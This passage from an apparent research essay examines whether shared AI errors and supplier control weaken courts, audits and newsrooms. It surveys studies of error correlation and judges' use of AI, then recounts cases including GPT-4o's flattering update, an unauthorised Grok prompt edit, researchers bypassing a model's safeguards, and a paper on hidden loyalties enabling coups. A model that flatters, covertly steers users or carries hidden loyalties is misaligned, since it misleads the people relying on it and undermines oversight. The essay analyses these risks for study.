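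They applied this to the two tests Kim and colleagues had used. When they treated all questions as equally difficult, they found strong correlations between models. When they let difficulty vary, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The nine model judges' errors look much as they would if some items were simply harder than others. Their figures imply that each judge was wrong on roughly a third of the items. With that error rate and a correlation of 0.39, the graded-difficulty model from the first section predicts that all nine will be wrong on about 5 per cent of items and all right on about 28 per cent. The actual figures were 5.1 and 29 per cent.

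Researchers rarely know in advance how hard a question is, so they estimate its difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, they will all fail the same questions, and this method will classify those questions as hard, so the blind spot won't show up in the results.

Jo and colleagues showed that how correlated a group of models appears depends on which other models are in the comparison. They expected OpenAI's models to be alike, but found no excess correlation when they analysed those models alone. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which correctly answered some of the questions that had seemed hard. Similarly, 40 programs of one type that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year seemed independent until the researchers added other types of program.

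A theorem shows that test data alone cannot settle whether AI models share errors beyond what the questions themselves explain. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, there is some null model under which every AI model answers independently once the type of question is known. Suppose models A and B fail a question and model C gets it right. The null model can assign this question to a type that A and B always fail and C always passes. Three models can produce only eight patterns of right and wrong on a question, so eight types are enough to reproduce any set of results. With *m* models, 2ᵐ types are enough. Such a null model attributes every shared error to the type of question.

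A second theorem shows that as a researcher gives the null model more ways to explain the results, the unexplained correlation between any two AI models shrinks towards zero. The researcher will therefore find monoculture everywhere if the null model is too simple, but can never find it if the null model is too flexible. Another theorem shows that varied models and questions make the estimates of difficulty more stable, because fewer combinations of difficulty and ability then fit the data equally well. This makes monoculture hardest to measure when the AI models are most alike.

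After these tests, Jo and colleagues could not say whether the models in HELM were a monoculture. Difficulty explained their agreement, but they may have been too similar for the calculation to show anything else. Jo and colleagues did conclude that there was some monoculture among the Hugging Face models. Those models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families, and neither overall accuracy nor skill at particular subjects explained the division.

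They recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, what the null model may account for, and then checking whether the result holds under every reasonable choice. None of the figures from Kim and colleagues, Manrique and colleagues or Spiro comes from a null model that allows for question difficulty, so the figures probably overstate how far models share errors for reasons other than difficulty. They are still useful as measures of how often models fail together, because an abuse goes unpunished if every AI system misses it, even if they all miss it only because it is hard to recognise.

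### What a fair human baseline would be

The question for checks on power is whether the same cases are hard for both AI models and people, which the tests so far can't show.

| What researchers compared | Different AI models | Random choice or unrelated errors | People on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, Hugging Face (Kim and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.13 | No data |
| Same wrong answer, HELM (Kim and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.33 | No data |
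| Same wrong answer, Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.33 | No data |
| Error correlation, nine judges | 0.39 | 0 | No data |
| Error correlation, forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | Well above 0 | Combined forecast only |
| Same answer, naming tasks (Ballestero and colleagues) | 0.37 | Depends on the topic | 0.14 |
| Overlap in research methods (Alizadeh and colleagues) | 0.55 | No clear figure | 0.45 |

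The two studies that compared models with individual people or teams on one task found that different models were more alike than people were, though neither study measured errors. The difference was large for naming things and small for research methods.

A fair human baseline would start with people who work in courts, audit offices, legislatures and newsrooms. Jo and colleagues point out that any human baseline requires choosing a particular group of people and deciding how varied they should be. Internet volunteers are a poor choice because they may be more varied than judges who share similar training, or less careful. The sample should also include people from different institutions and both parties, since a judge and an auditor may share fewer errors than two judges do.

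These people should then judge the same cases as the models, with the same documents. The Colombian test shows why. All 15 models failed the same five of its 305 questions. One of the five concerned a government resolution that the models had not received, and Manrique and colleagues classed another as ambiguous. A lawyer who had the resolution might have answered the first easily, while lawyers might have disagreed about the second. Without a human group for comparison, both count as the same kind of shared failure.

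The researchers would need to know the right answer to each case. Clancy and colleagues' survey of federal judges measures disagreement rather than error, because there is no correct sentence for a bank robber. Real scandals have known answers, but using them would make the human checks look better than they are, because the public knows about a scandal only if somebody caught it. Researchers could avoid this by planting abuses in invented files and including other files with nothing wrong. If four checks each fail one time in ten with a correlation of 0.3, all four fail together on between 1 and 3 per cent of cases, so researchers would need roughly 300 to 800 planted abuses to see ten joint failures.

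Finally, the researchers could estimate each case's difficulty from the people's answers instead of the models'. Suppose every model misses the same 20 of 400 planted abuses. If most auditors and judges also miss those 20, the abuses are hard for everybody, and replacing people with AI would add little joint failure. If nine in ten auditors catch them, the models share a weakness that most people lack, and an audit office that switched to AI would stop catching those 20, even if its overall catch rate rose.

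## Does AI advice make human decision-makers more alike?

Errors that AI models share do harm only when people act on them. If every auditor in a country asked the same AI system about a contract and then ignored its answer, the auditors would fail together no more often than before. The effect on checks therefore depends on how working with AI changes people's decisions.

If two judges use the same AI assistant, it could make their wording more alike by polishing both of their rulings, their ideas more alike by suggesting the same arguments, and their decisions more alike by recommending the same verdict. Only the effect on decisions directly makes checks fail together. Shared wording is mostly harmless, but shared ideas matter if nobody thinks of the question that would expose an abuse. Researchers know much more about AI's effects on wording and ideas than about its effects on decisions.

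### Ideas and writing

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* that people who received story ideas from an AI model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6 per cent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 per cent from people working without it.

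Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how this loss grows as more people adopt the same system. They paid online volunteers to write short stories and to explain odd events, such as stars vanishing from the night sky. Some worked alone, some edited an AI draft, some gave the AI a draft to finish, and some took ideas from the AI and wrote the answer themselves. The researchers also collected answers from the AI alone to represent people who simply copy. They measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers.

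Without AI, one person blamed the vanishing stars on aliens, another on a cloud and a third on an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's answers blamed a sheet or wave of dark matter. To check the diversity measure, three people took batches of 20 answers and grouped those that gave much the same explanation.

| How people used AI | Different explanations among 20 answers | Diversity (people alone = 1) |
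|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Copied one model's answer | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Took one model's ideas and wrote the answer | 7.7 | 0.98 |

In the main experiment, the answers people wrote themselves from AI ideas were also about as diverse as those of people working alone. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answer. If the same holds in an audit office, an auditor who reads an AI system's list of warning signs and writes her own finding keeps more independence than one who gives it her notes and signs the result. But the volunteers were told to be creative, while an auditor's task is to be right, so it is good for every auditor to give the same answer when a contract is plainly corrupt.

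The loss of diversity is small at first and then accelerates. On Nguyen and colleagues' figures, an AI answer differs from a human one about as much as two human answers differ from each other. Two answers are therefore unusually alike only if both people copied the AI, which happens in x² of pairs when a share *x* of people copy. This gives approximately

diversity = 1 − 0.67x²

A group loses about 4 per cent of its diversity if a quarter of its members copy the AI, 17 per cent if half do, and 67 per cent if everyone does. When the researchers let 50 people choose whether to copy, half did, and diversity fell by 16 per cent, almost exactly as predicted. A newsroom or court that adopts a system early therefore does little to make institutions more alike, but adopting it when most others already use it reduces diversity much more.

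Individuals have good reason to copy. The group that could copy scored 24 per cent higher for quality and spent 40 per cent less time than people without AI, even though only half of its members copied. An overworked official would be similarly tempted, and would notice the better report and the time saved but not the loss of variety across institutions.

The effect may also persist after people stop using AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that people's work remained alike after they lost access to AI. If the same is true of officials, replacing a faulty system would not immediately restore their differences. But the study is weak evidence about courts, because habits formed in creative exercises may not resemble habits of judging evidence.

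### What officials use AI for

Many officials already use AI, though surveys usually measure whether they use it, not whether they follow its advice. In a 2024 UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal professionals in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI tools for work. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) reports that 56 per cent of British journalists used AI for work at least once a week in late 2024. The most common use was transcribing recordings, which is unlikely to change a journalist's judgement. In 2025 the US House of Representatives began giving staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, but access doesn't show that staff use it, let alone follow its advice.

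The most detailed evidence on judges comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which describes an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total. With the judiciary's help, the researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT finds the ten best-matching passages in about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and laws, and the model uses them to write an answer.

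The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT and a course on using it, 180 to receive JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 to take only the general course. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent it about 212 prompts each on average, compared with about 25 for those who received it with the general course.

Mehmood and colleagues classified the prompts by what judges wanted from the tool. Nearly 60 per cent were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and wanted help carrying it out, for example by editing a ruling. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to do part of the judging, such as deciding whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail. By a narrower measure, the average judge asked what the ruling in a case should be in about 8 per cent of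 conversations.

Requests for information can also lead judges to make the same mistake. If JudgeGPT misstated the deadline for filing a claim, every judge who asked about it and did not check would apply the wrong deadline. The course warned judges about open-ended legal questions, and judges who took it asked fewer such questions and used JudgeGPT more to summarise and improve text.

The evidence that JudgeGPT changed judges' wording is weak. Mehmood and colleagues ran rulings from 191 judges through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified about 15 per cent of the text as AI-written in the group without JudgeGPT. The estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after the specific course, and 28 points higher for those who used it after the general course. The second estimate is very imprecise, and it is odd because judges who took the general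 course used the tool far less. A stricter statistical test could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect in either group. Even a large effect would matter little if judges used the tool only to polish reasons they had reached themselves.

### Do judges decide more alike?

*Courts of Tomorrow* reports the largest experiment on AI in courts. It measures how many cases judges resolved, how often people appealed and how good the written rulings were. Its main text reports no measure of how much the judges differed from one another, so it leaves open whether they became more alike.

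Districts with more judges trained to use JudgeGPT resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate an increase of 6.3 per cent in a district where a fifth of judges had received JudgeGPT and the course. This figure may be unreliable, because a summary table lists shares of trained judges as high as 48, and a share can't exceed 1. But if the estimate is roughly right, courts with long backlogs have a strong reason to adopt such a tool even if it makes their judgements less varied.

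Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent of the average rate, and Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that faster work did not reduce quality. The appeal rate is a reasonable test of quality as long as the people who decide whether to appeal, and the judges who hear the appeals, can see mistakes that the first judge missed. It is a worse test if they use the same tool as the first judge. Suppose JudgeGPT misreads a rule about bail, the trial judge follows it, and the defendant's lawyer and the appeal judge get the same answer. The lawyer may not appeal, and the appeal would fail if he did. Appeals and reversals would then become less common, as they would if the rulings had improved. Reversals take years to appear in the records, so the researchers could not study them yet.

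In the survey after the courses, about 55 per cent of the judges in the group without JudgeGPT said they used AI often in their judicial work, which most of the paper defines as at least once or twice a week. Only about a quarter of all the judges had reported being familiar with such tools at the start. The judges in the group without JudgeGPT had volunteered for a course on technology, so they probably used AI more than judges outside the experiment. Assignment to JudgeGPT with the specific course raised the share who used AI often by only about 13 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares judges who had one AI assistant with judges many of whom had found another. If it showed no difference in how much the judges in the two groups varied, AI might still have made the judges within each group more alike.

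A researcher could test for convergence by comparing judges' bail decisions in districts that assign cases at random, much as Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared asylum judges. If bail rates vary less among judges who use JudgeGPT than among those who don't, after allowing for chance, the users have become more alike. The researcher would also have to check which decisions were right, since judges can become more alike by giving up either good habits or bad ones.

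Risk scores, an older kind of advice, provide more evidence on decisions. Many American courts give judges these scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Building a Better Lawyer* and conclude that the effects have mostly been small or absent. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of more than 1.4 million people. It found that risk scores slightly reduced how often courts detained people, but the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded studies with a risk of bias.

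One reason may be that officials ignore the scores, and advice they ignore can't make them fail together. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the practitioners who had to use such tools complied only formally, often making decisions that did not fit the score. They also cite a study in which the effect of the scores faded over time, probably because judges went back to their old habits.

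In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores influenced judges' decisions, but judges were more lenient than the scores recommended towards young defendants and less lenient towards black defendants. The overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. Judges would have become more alike if they had all followed the scores, but some of their departures went in the same direction, so a bias that judges share can persist even when they all receive the same advice.

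A wider spread of decisions does not show that judges have become less alike. In an experiment in Polk County, Iowa, Danser and colleagues found that risk scores led judges to impose both lenient and harsh pretrial conditions more often. The judges could still have become more alike if the scores led them all to be lenient with the same defendants and harsh with the same others. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to know how several judges would have treated the same defendant.

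Judges' responses to scores are also a poor guide to how they will respond to chatbots. A score is a single number with no argument, and a judge who dislikes it can easily set it aside. JudgeGPT gives reasons, cites rulings and can draft the decision, so it can influence a judge at more points. But it might also be easier to resist, since a judge can open the cited ruling and may find that it doesn't support the answer.

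AI can also change what people look at before they make a decision. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students complaints from private lawsuits, some with a one-sentence AI summary, some with AI-highlighted passages, some with both and some with neither. The students had to find particular content in the complaint and judge its quality. Highlighting made them about 30 per cent faster without lowering the measured quality of their work, while summaries made no difference. If several offices used the same highlighting, their staff would probably read the same passages closely and skim the rest. This helps all of them when the software highlights the right passages. But if it misses a clause that hides a bribe, they may all skim past it, and a test that used only well-highlighted documents would not reveal this.

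### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Forecasts are easier to score. Spiro, whose tests of model forecasts appear in the last section, also looked for signs that AI had influenced the human forecasters on Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023.

The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but forecasters also move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' answers were often close to the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no detectable effect of the models on the crowd. He estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between their forecasts (95 per cent confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). With 179 questions, he had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that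 small.

Despite its low power, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a pull of about 0.6 points in every 10, which is still small, so the result makes a strong pull by early 2023 unlikely. But that was only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, so the result can't show what forecasters do now. The models in the study are also newer than the ChatGPT of February 2023, so a forecaster who copied ChatGPT's answers then would have copied a different model.

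The crowd's forecasts also varied no less from question to question after the launch than before. This test did not measure how much forecasters disagreed with one another on the same question, so it doesn't show whether their views converged. Metaculus also combines individual forecasts by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones, so a minority who copied an AI model might not have moved the combined forecast.

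People's errors already resembled the models' before ChatGPT, and Spiro tested whether the resemblance had grown since. Across the five topics, the correlation was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 among questions settled afterwards. It should have risen if forecasters had adopted the models' biases. On technology, forecasters went from overestimating the chance of events to underestimating it by about 8 points. Spiro suggests they might have learned to correct for the optimism of AI systems. But the later figures come from only 60 questions, eight of them about technology, and the change was not statistically significant.

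The earlier resemblance, if real, matters more for checks, because AI could then prolong human errors without making people more alike. Spiro argues that a forecaster with a biased view may change her mind when a colleague disagrees, but an AI model with the same bias will confirm it. Two officials who share a mistake will fail together even without AI. If each asks an AI system for a second opinion and its answer matches theirs, they have less reason to check whether they are wrong.

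### When weaker performers catch up

AI can make people more alike by helping the weakest most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer support workers by 15 per cent on average, but it helped less skilled workers much more and did little for the most skilled. If AI does the same for auditors, the weakest will miss fewer frauds, and few people would object to that loss of variety.

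The benefit depends on the AI system being right. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave consultants tasks with and without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had performed below average improved by 43 per cent and the others by 17 per cent. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model would probably get wrong, because the answer depended on details in interview notes. About 84 per cent of consultants solved it without AI, compared with between 60 and 70 per cent with AI, so the failure rate roughly doubled.

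This is the clearest evidence that people can follow AI into an error most of them would have avoided. It doesn't measure how correlated their failures were, and the model is old. But it is consistent with the shared blind spots the last section described in models, because the extra failures came from a weakness that the model had and most consultants lacked. Averaging over all the tasks would have made AI look like a clear improvement.

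People can also become more alike while the gap between strong and weak performers grows. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform that offered AI analysis of their games. Stronger players used the analysis more often and learned more from it, so the gap in skill widened. But players also tended to specialise in the same areas of the game. The range of ability in a group is therefore not a reliable sign of how alike its members think.

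### How much deference would it take?

A simple extension of the earlier shared-draw model shows how far officials would have to rely on AI before it mattered. Suppose each official follows the same AI system on a share *d* of matters, chosen independently, and uses his own judgement on the rest. Suppose also that the AI system fails as often as people do. Let r₀ be the correlation between two officials who both use their own judgement. If the AI system's failures have nothing to do with people's, then

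correlation = d² + (1 − d)²·r₀

Both officials follow the AI on d² of matters, and on those they always succeed or fail together. Neither follows it on (1 − d)² of matters, and there their failures are as correlated as they would be without it. On the remaining matters only one follows the AI, so their failures are unrelated.

If the AI system's errors correlate with people's as strongly as two officials' errors correlate with each other, the correlation on those remaining matters is also r₀, and the formula becomes d² + (1 − d²)·r₀. The table uses r₀ = 0.3.

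| Share of matters on which each official follows AI | AI errors unrelated to people's | AI errors as close to people's as colleagues' are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A little reliance on AI can make officials fail together less often, because on some matters one of them relies on AI instead of the party, source or fear he shares with the others. In the first column, the correlation doesn't rise above its starting point until officials follow AI on about 46 per cent of matters. In the second column it rises from the start, though only slightly at first. Spiro's comparison of people and models before ChatGPT is limited evidence, but it makes the second column more plausible.

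Both columns assume that officials choose independently when to follow the AI system. In practice they may all follow it on the same matters, such as technical contracts that few of them understand. If every official follows it on the same fifth of matters and never on the others, the correlation rises from the table's 0.23 or 0.33 to 0.44, because the officials always succeed or fail together on that fifth.

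The average rate at which officials follow AI can therefore look harmless even when one kind of case has almost no independent check. A fifth of JudgeGPT prompts handed over part of the judging, but that figure doesn't show whether this is happening, because one case can produce many prompts and judges may reject the answers. Sorting the prompts in the chat logs by type of case could help. It would be more worrying if, in a few difficult areas of law, most judges asked for a ruling and then adopted it than if the same number of requests were spread evenly across the courts' work.

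## Can one company or government change the AI in many institutions at once?

If officials follow an AI system on many matters, whoever can change the system can change the advice they all receive. This influence would differ in kind from older ones if it worked without threats and before anyone in the institutions noticed. Companies and governments have already changed or withdrawn widely used AI systems in a single step, so we can examine how close they came to having this kind of influence.

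### How a change reaches the user

Most people who use AI at work send their questions over the internet to a model running on machines that belong to the supplier or to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The supplier can change what happens at several points between the question and the answer.

An AI company can replace a model with a newly trained one under the same product name. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation and that users don't normally see. This takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. An institution that builds its own tool on a company's model, as the makers of JudgeGPT did in Pakistan, usually writes its own system prompt. A change to ChatGPT's system prompt would therefore not reach judges using JudgeGPT, but a new model might.

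Many suppliers also run filters, smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers and block some of them. A supplier can tighten a filter without changing the model, and it can also cut off access. A cloud company can cut off access too, deliberately or through a fault. Rival AI suppliers rent machines from the same few cloud companies, so one fault can interrupt several suppliers.

### Changes that companies made

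On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which OpenAI had not intended. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had started rewarding the model in training for users' thumbs-up ratings, among other changes, and that together these had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

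OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Of the known cases, this episode comes closest to steering without threats or warning, although nobody intended it. There is no evidence that any court, newsroom or audit office decided anything differently, and much of the episode fell on a weekend. Flattery would have made auditors surer of what they already believed, whether or not they suspected fraud. Their opinions need not have become more alike, but they would have been less likely to discover their own mistakes.

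Changing the instructions is quicker and can be aimed at one subject. Somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a company post in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised. It had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, and had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly left out sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

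Users caught the May change within a day because Grok raised the subject where it made no sense. An instruction to leave out one minister's name, or to mention a claim only when somebody asked about it, would have been harder to spot. The February change was more like these, and users found it too, but we can't tell how many such changes have gone unnoticed.

### When a model disappears

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after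 the order.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including those of its rivals, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter before the model returned. The filter blocks the researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, and those go to an older model instead. The order took the model away from every user in one evening, and the model behaved differently when it returned.

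Few institutions can have depended on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order against an established model would have been more serious. If it had covered the OpenAI models that JudgeGPT runs on, the Pakistani judges who use JudgeGPT could have lost it overnight because of a dispute that had nothing to do with Pakistan.

Judges who lose an AI tool at least know it's gone and that they have to go back to the case file. The threat of withdrawal may do more harm than withdrawal itself, because a court that can't clear its backlog without the tool has a reason not to offend whoever can take it away.

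One company can also disrupt many institutions at once through ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment and Sky News in Britain went off the air for part of the morning. Some customers had set the program to stay on an older version as a precaution, but they received the faulty file too, because that setting did not cover files of its type. Customers needed about ten days to get 99 per cent of the machines working again.

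AI adds a new risk to the old problem of shared software. Unlike a crashed computer, an AI system can mislead people, because it can keep working normally while its advice changes.

### Steering by the customer

Governments are large customers, so they can influence what suppliers make. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed guidance in December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), under which developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements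 into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, MeriTalk reported. New contracts must include the principles, agencies should amend old contracts where practicable, and staff must have a way to report models that break the rules. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) put this into effect on 8 May with mandatory procedures for the whole department. These changes to contracts and paperwork don't establish that any model now answers differently. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the guidance read more like the rules for any high-risk contract than like the order behind it.

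The power comes from deciding what counts as neutral. An administration that classed accurate criticism of itself as partisan could press every supplier to remove it. Buying from three companies would not protect an agency, because all three want the government's business. The exception for judgements that the user can see is a partial safeguard, since it favours openness over hidden instructions. But a supplier might still quietly adjust its model to keep federal business, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from the many other changes between versions.

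### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Trump administration used its power as a customer much more bluntly in 2026. This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

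On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. In a social media post on the afternoon of 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

Agencies started to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed the models from its systems and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. The judge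 listed 13 departments and agencies that had acted by early March, though some of the agencies Anthropic sued had done nothing or taken only interim steps. The court suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. Its injunction restored the earlier position but left agencies free to change suppliers lawfully.

In August the same court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying its newest model in April. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, made under a law that covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain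 Under FASCSA*, 2026). Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, wrote for the majority. Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

The Defense Department had set itself a 30 September deadline to end its use of Anthropic's products. The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

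The officials who imposed the ban said they feared that Anthropic could steer them. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, warned that it could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. But the evidence showed that once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The company can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

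The government dropped the claim, but the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court was right on the narrow technical point that a fixed copy prevents later changes but keeps whatever tendencies the company trained into it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier means no harm, and that accountable officials should make the decisions. This argument applies well beyond the military, since a court or an audit office that relied on a single supplier would have the same reason to worry.

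### Steering people without AI

The agencies that dropped Claude within a week did so because a president told them to. The order did not go through software, so the case is also evidence of how quickly people in a hierarchy can obey.

Some hierarchies give people more chance to refuse. In the British parliament, whips tell their party's members how to vote and can punish those who disobey. In September 2019, Boris Johnson's government warned Conservative members that it would expel any who backed a move to stop Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. Twenty-one backed it anyway, and the government lost the vote and expelled them from the parliamentary party.

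Dismissals are harder to keep secret. On 20 October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening. The refusals delayed the firing by a few hours, but they turned it into a national scandal, and within two weeks the administration had to appoint another prosecutor.

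Media owners can give the same order to many newsrooms. In March 2018 Sinclair, an American company with more than 190 local television stations, told its news anchors to record a message that warned viewers about false stories in other media. CNN obtained the script and reported on it early that month. On 31 March the website Deadspin published a video of dozens of anchors reciting it in unison, and millions of people watched it. A station in Madison, Wisconsin, declined to broadcast the message and a producer in Nebraska resigned, but most staff complied.

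The script was less important than the changes that drew less attention. *Local News and National Politics* (Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain, 2019) compared stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 with others in the same markets. Sinclair's stations began to cover more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right.

| Case | Time to take effect | Reach | How people found out | Who could have refused |
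|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair script, 2018 | Weeks | Dozens of television stations | A leak, then a video | Anchors, producers, station managers |
| Order to drop Anthropic, 2026 | Hours to about a week | At least 13 agencies | The president announced it | Agency heads and their staff |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Two days | About 500 million weekly users | Users noticed the flattery | OpenAI staff |
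| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Less than a day | People who used Grok on X | Grok's answers were bizarre | xAI's reviewers, but the editor bypassed them |
| Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | One evening | Every user of the model | Anthropic announced it | Anthropic |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | The machines crashed | CrowdStrike staff |

Changes to AI and other software reached more people, mostly in less time, though a president acted almost as fast within his own government. Changes made through people aren't always easier to see, since Sinclair's gradual shift was harder to notice than Grok's outburst. The clearest difference, shown in the last column, is how many people had to go along with the change. Sinclair needed hundreds of people to change what its stations broadcast, while the AI changes needed only a few people at the supplier and no agreement from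 the institutions that used the system.

### Who would refuse?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this kind of control makes AI dangerous in the hands of somebody who wants to seize power. As Kulveit and colleagues do, the paper starts from the fact that soldiers and officials can refuse orders, leak the plan or resign. AI systems doing the same work might not do any of these things. The paper warns about systems that openly obey one leader and about hidden loyalties that a few insiders could train into a model. If AI helps to build later models, it might pass on those loyalties.

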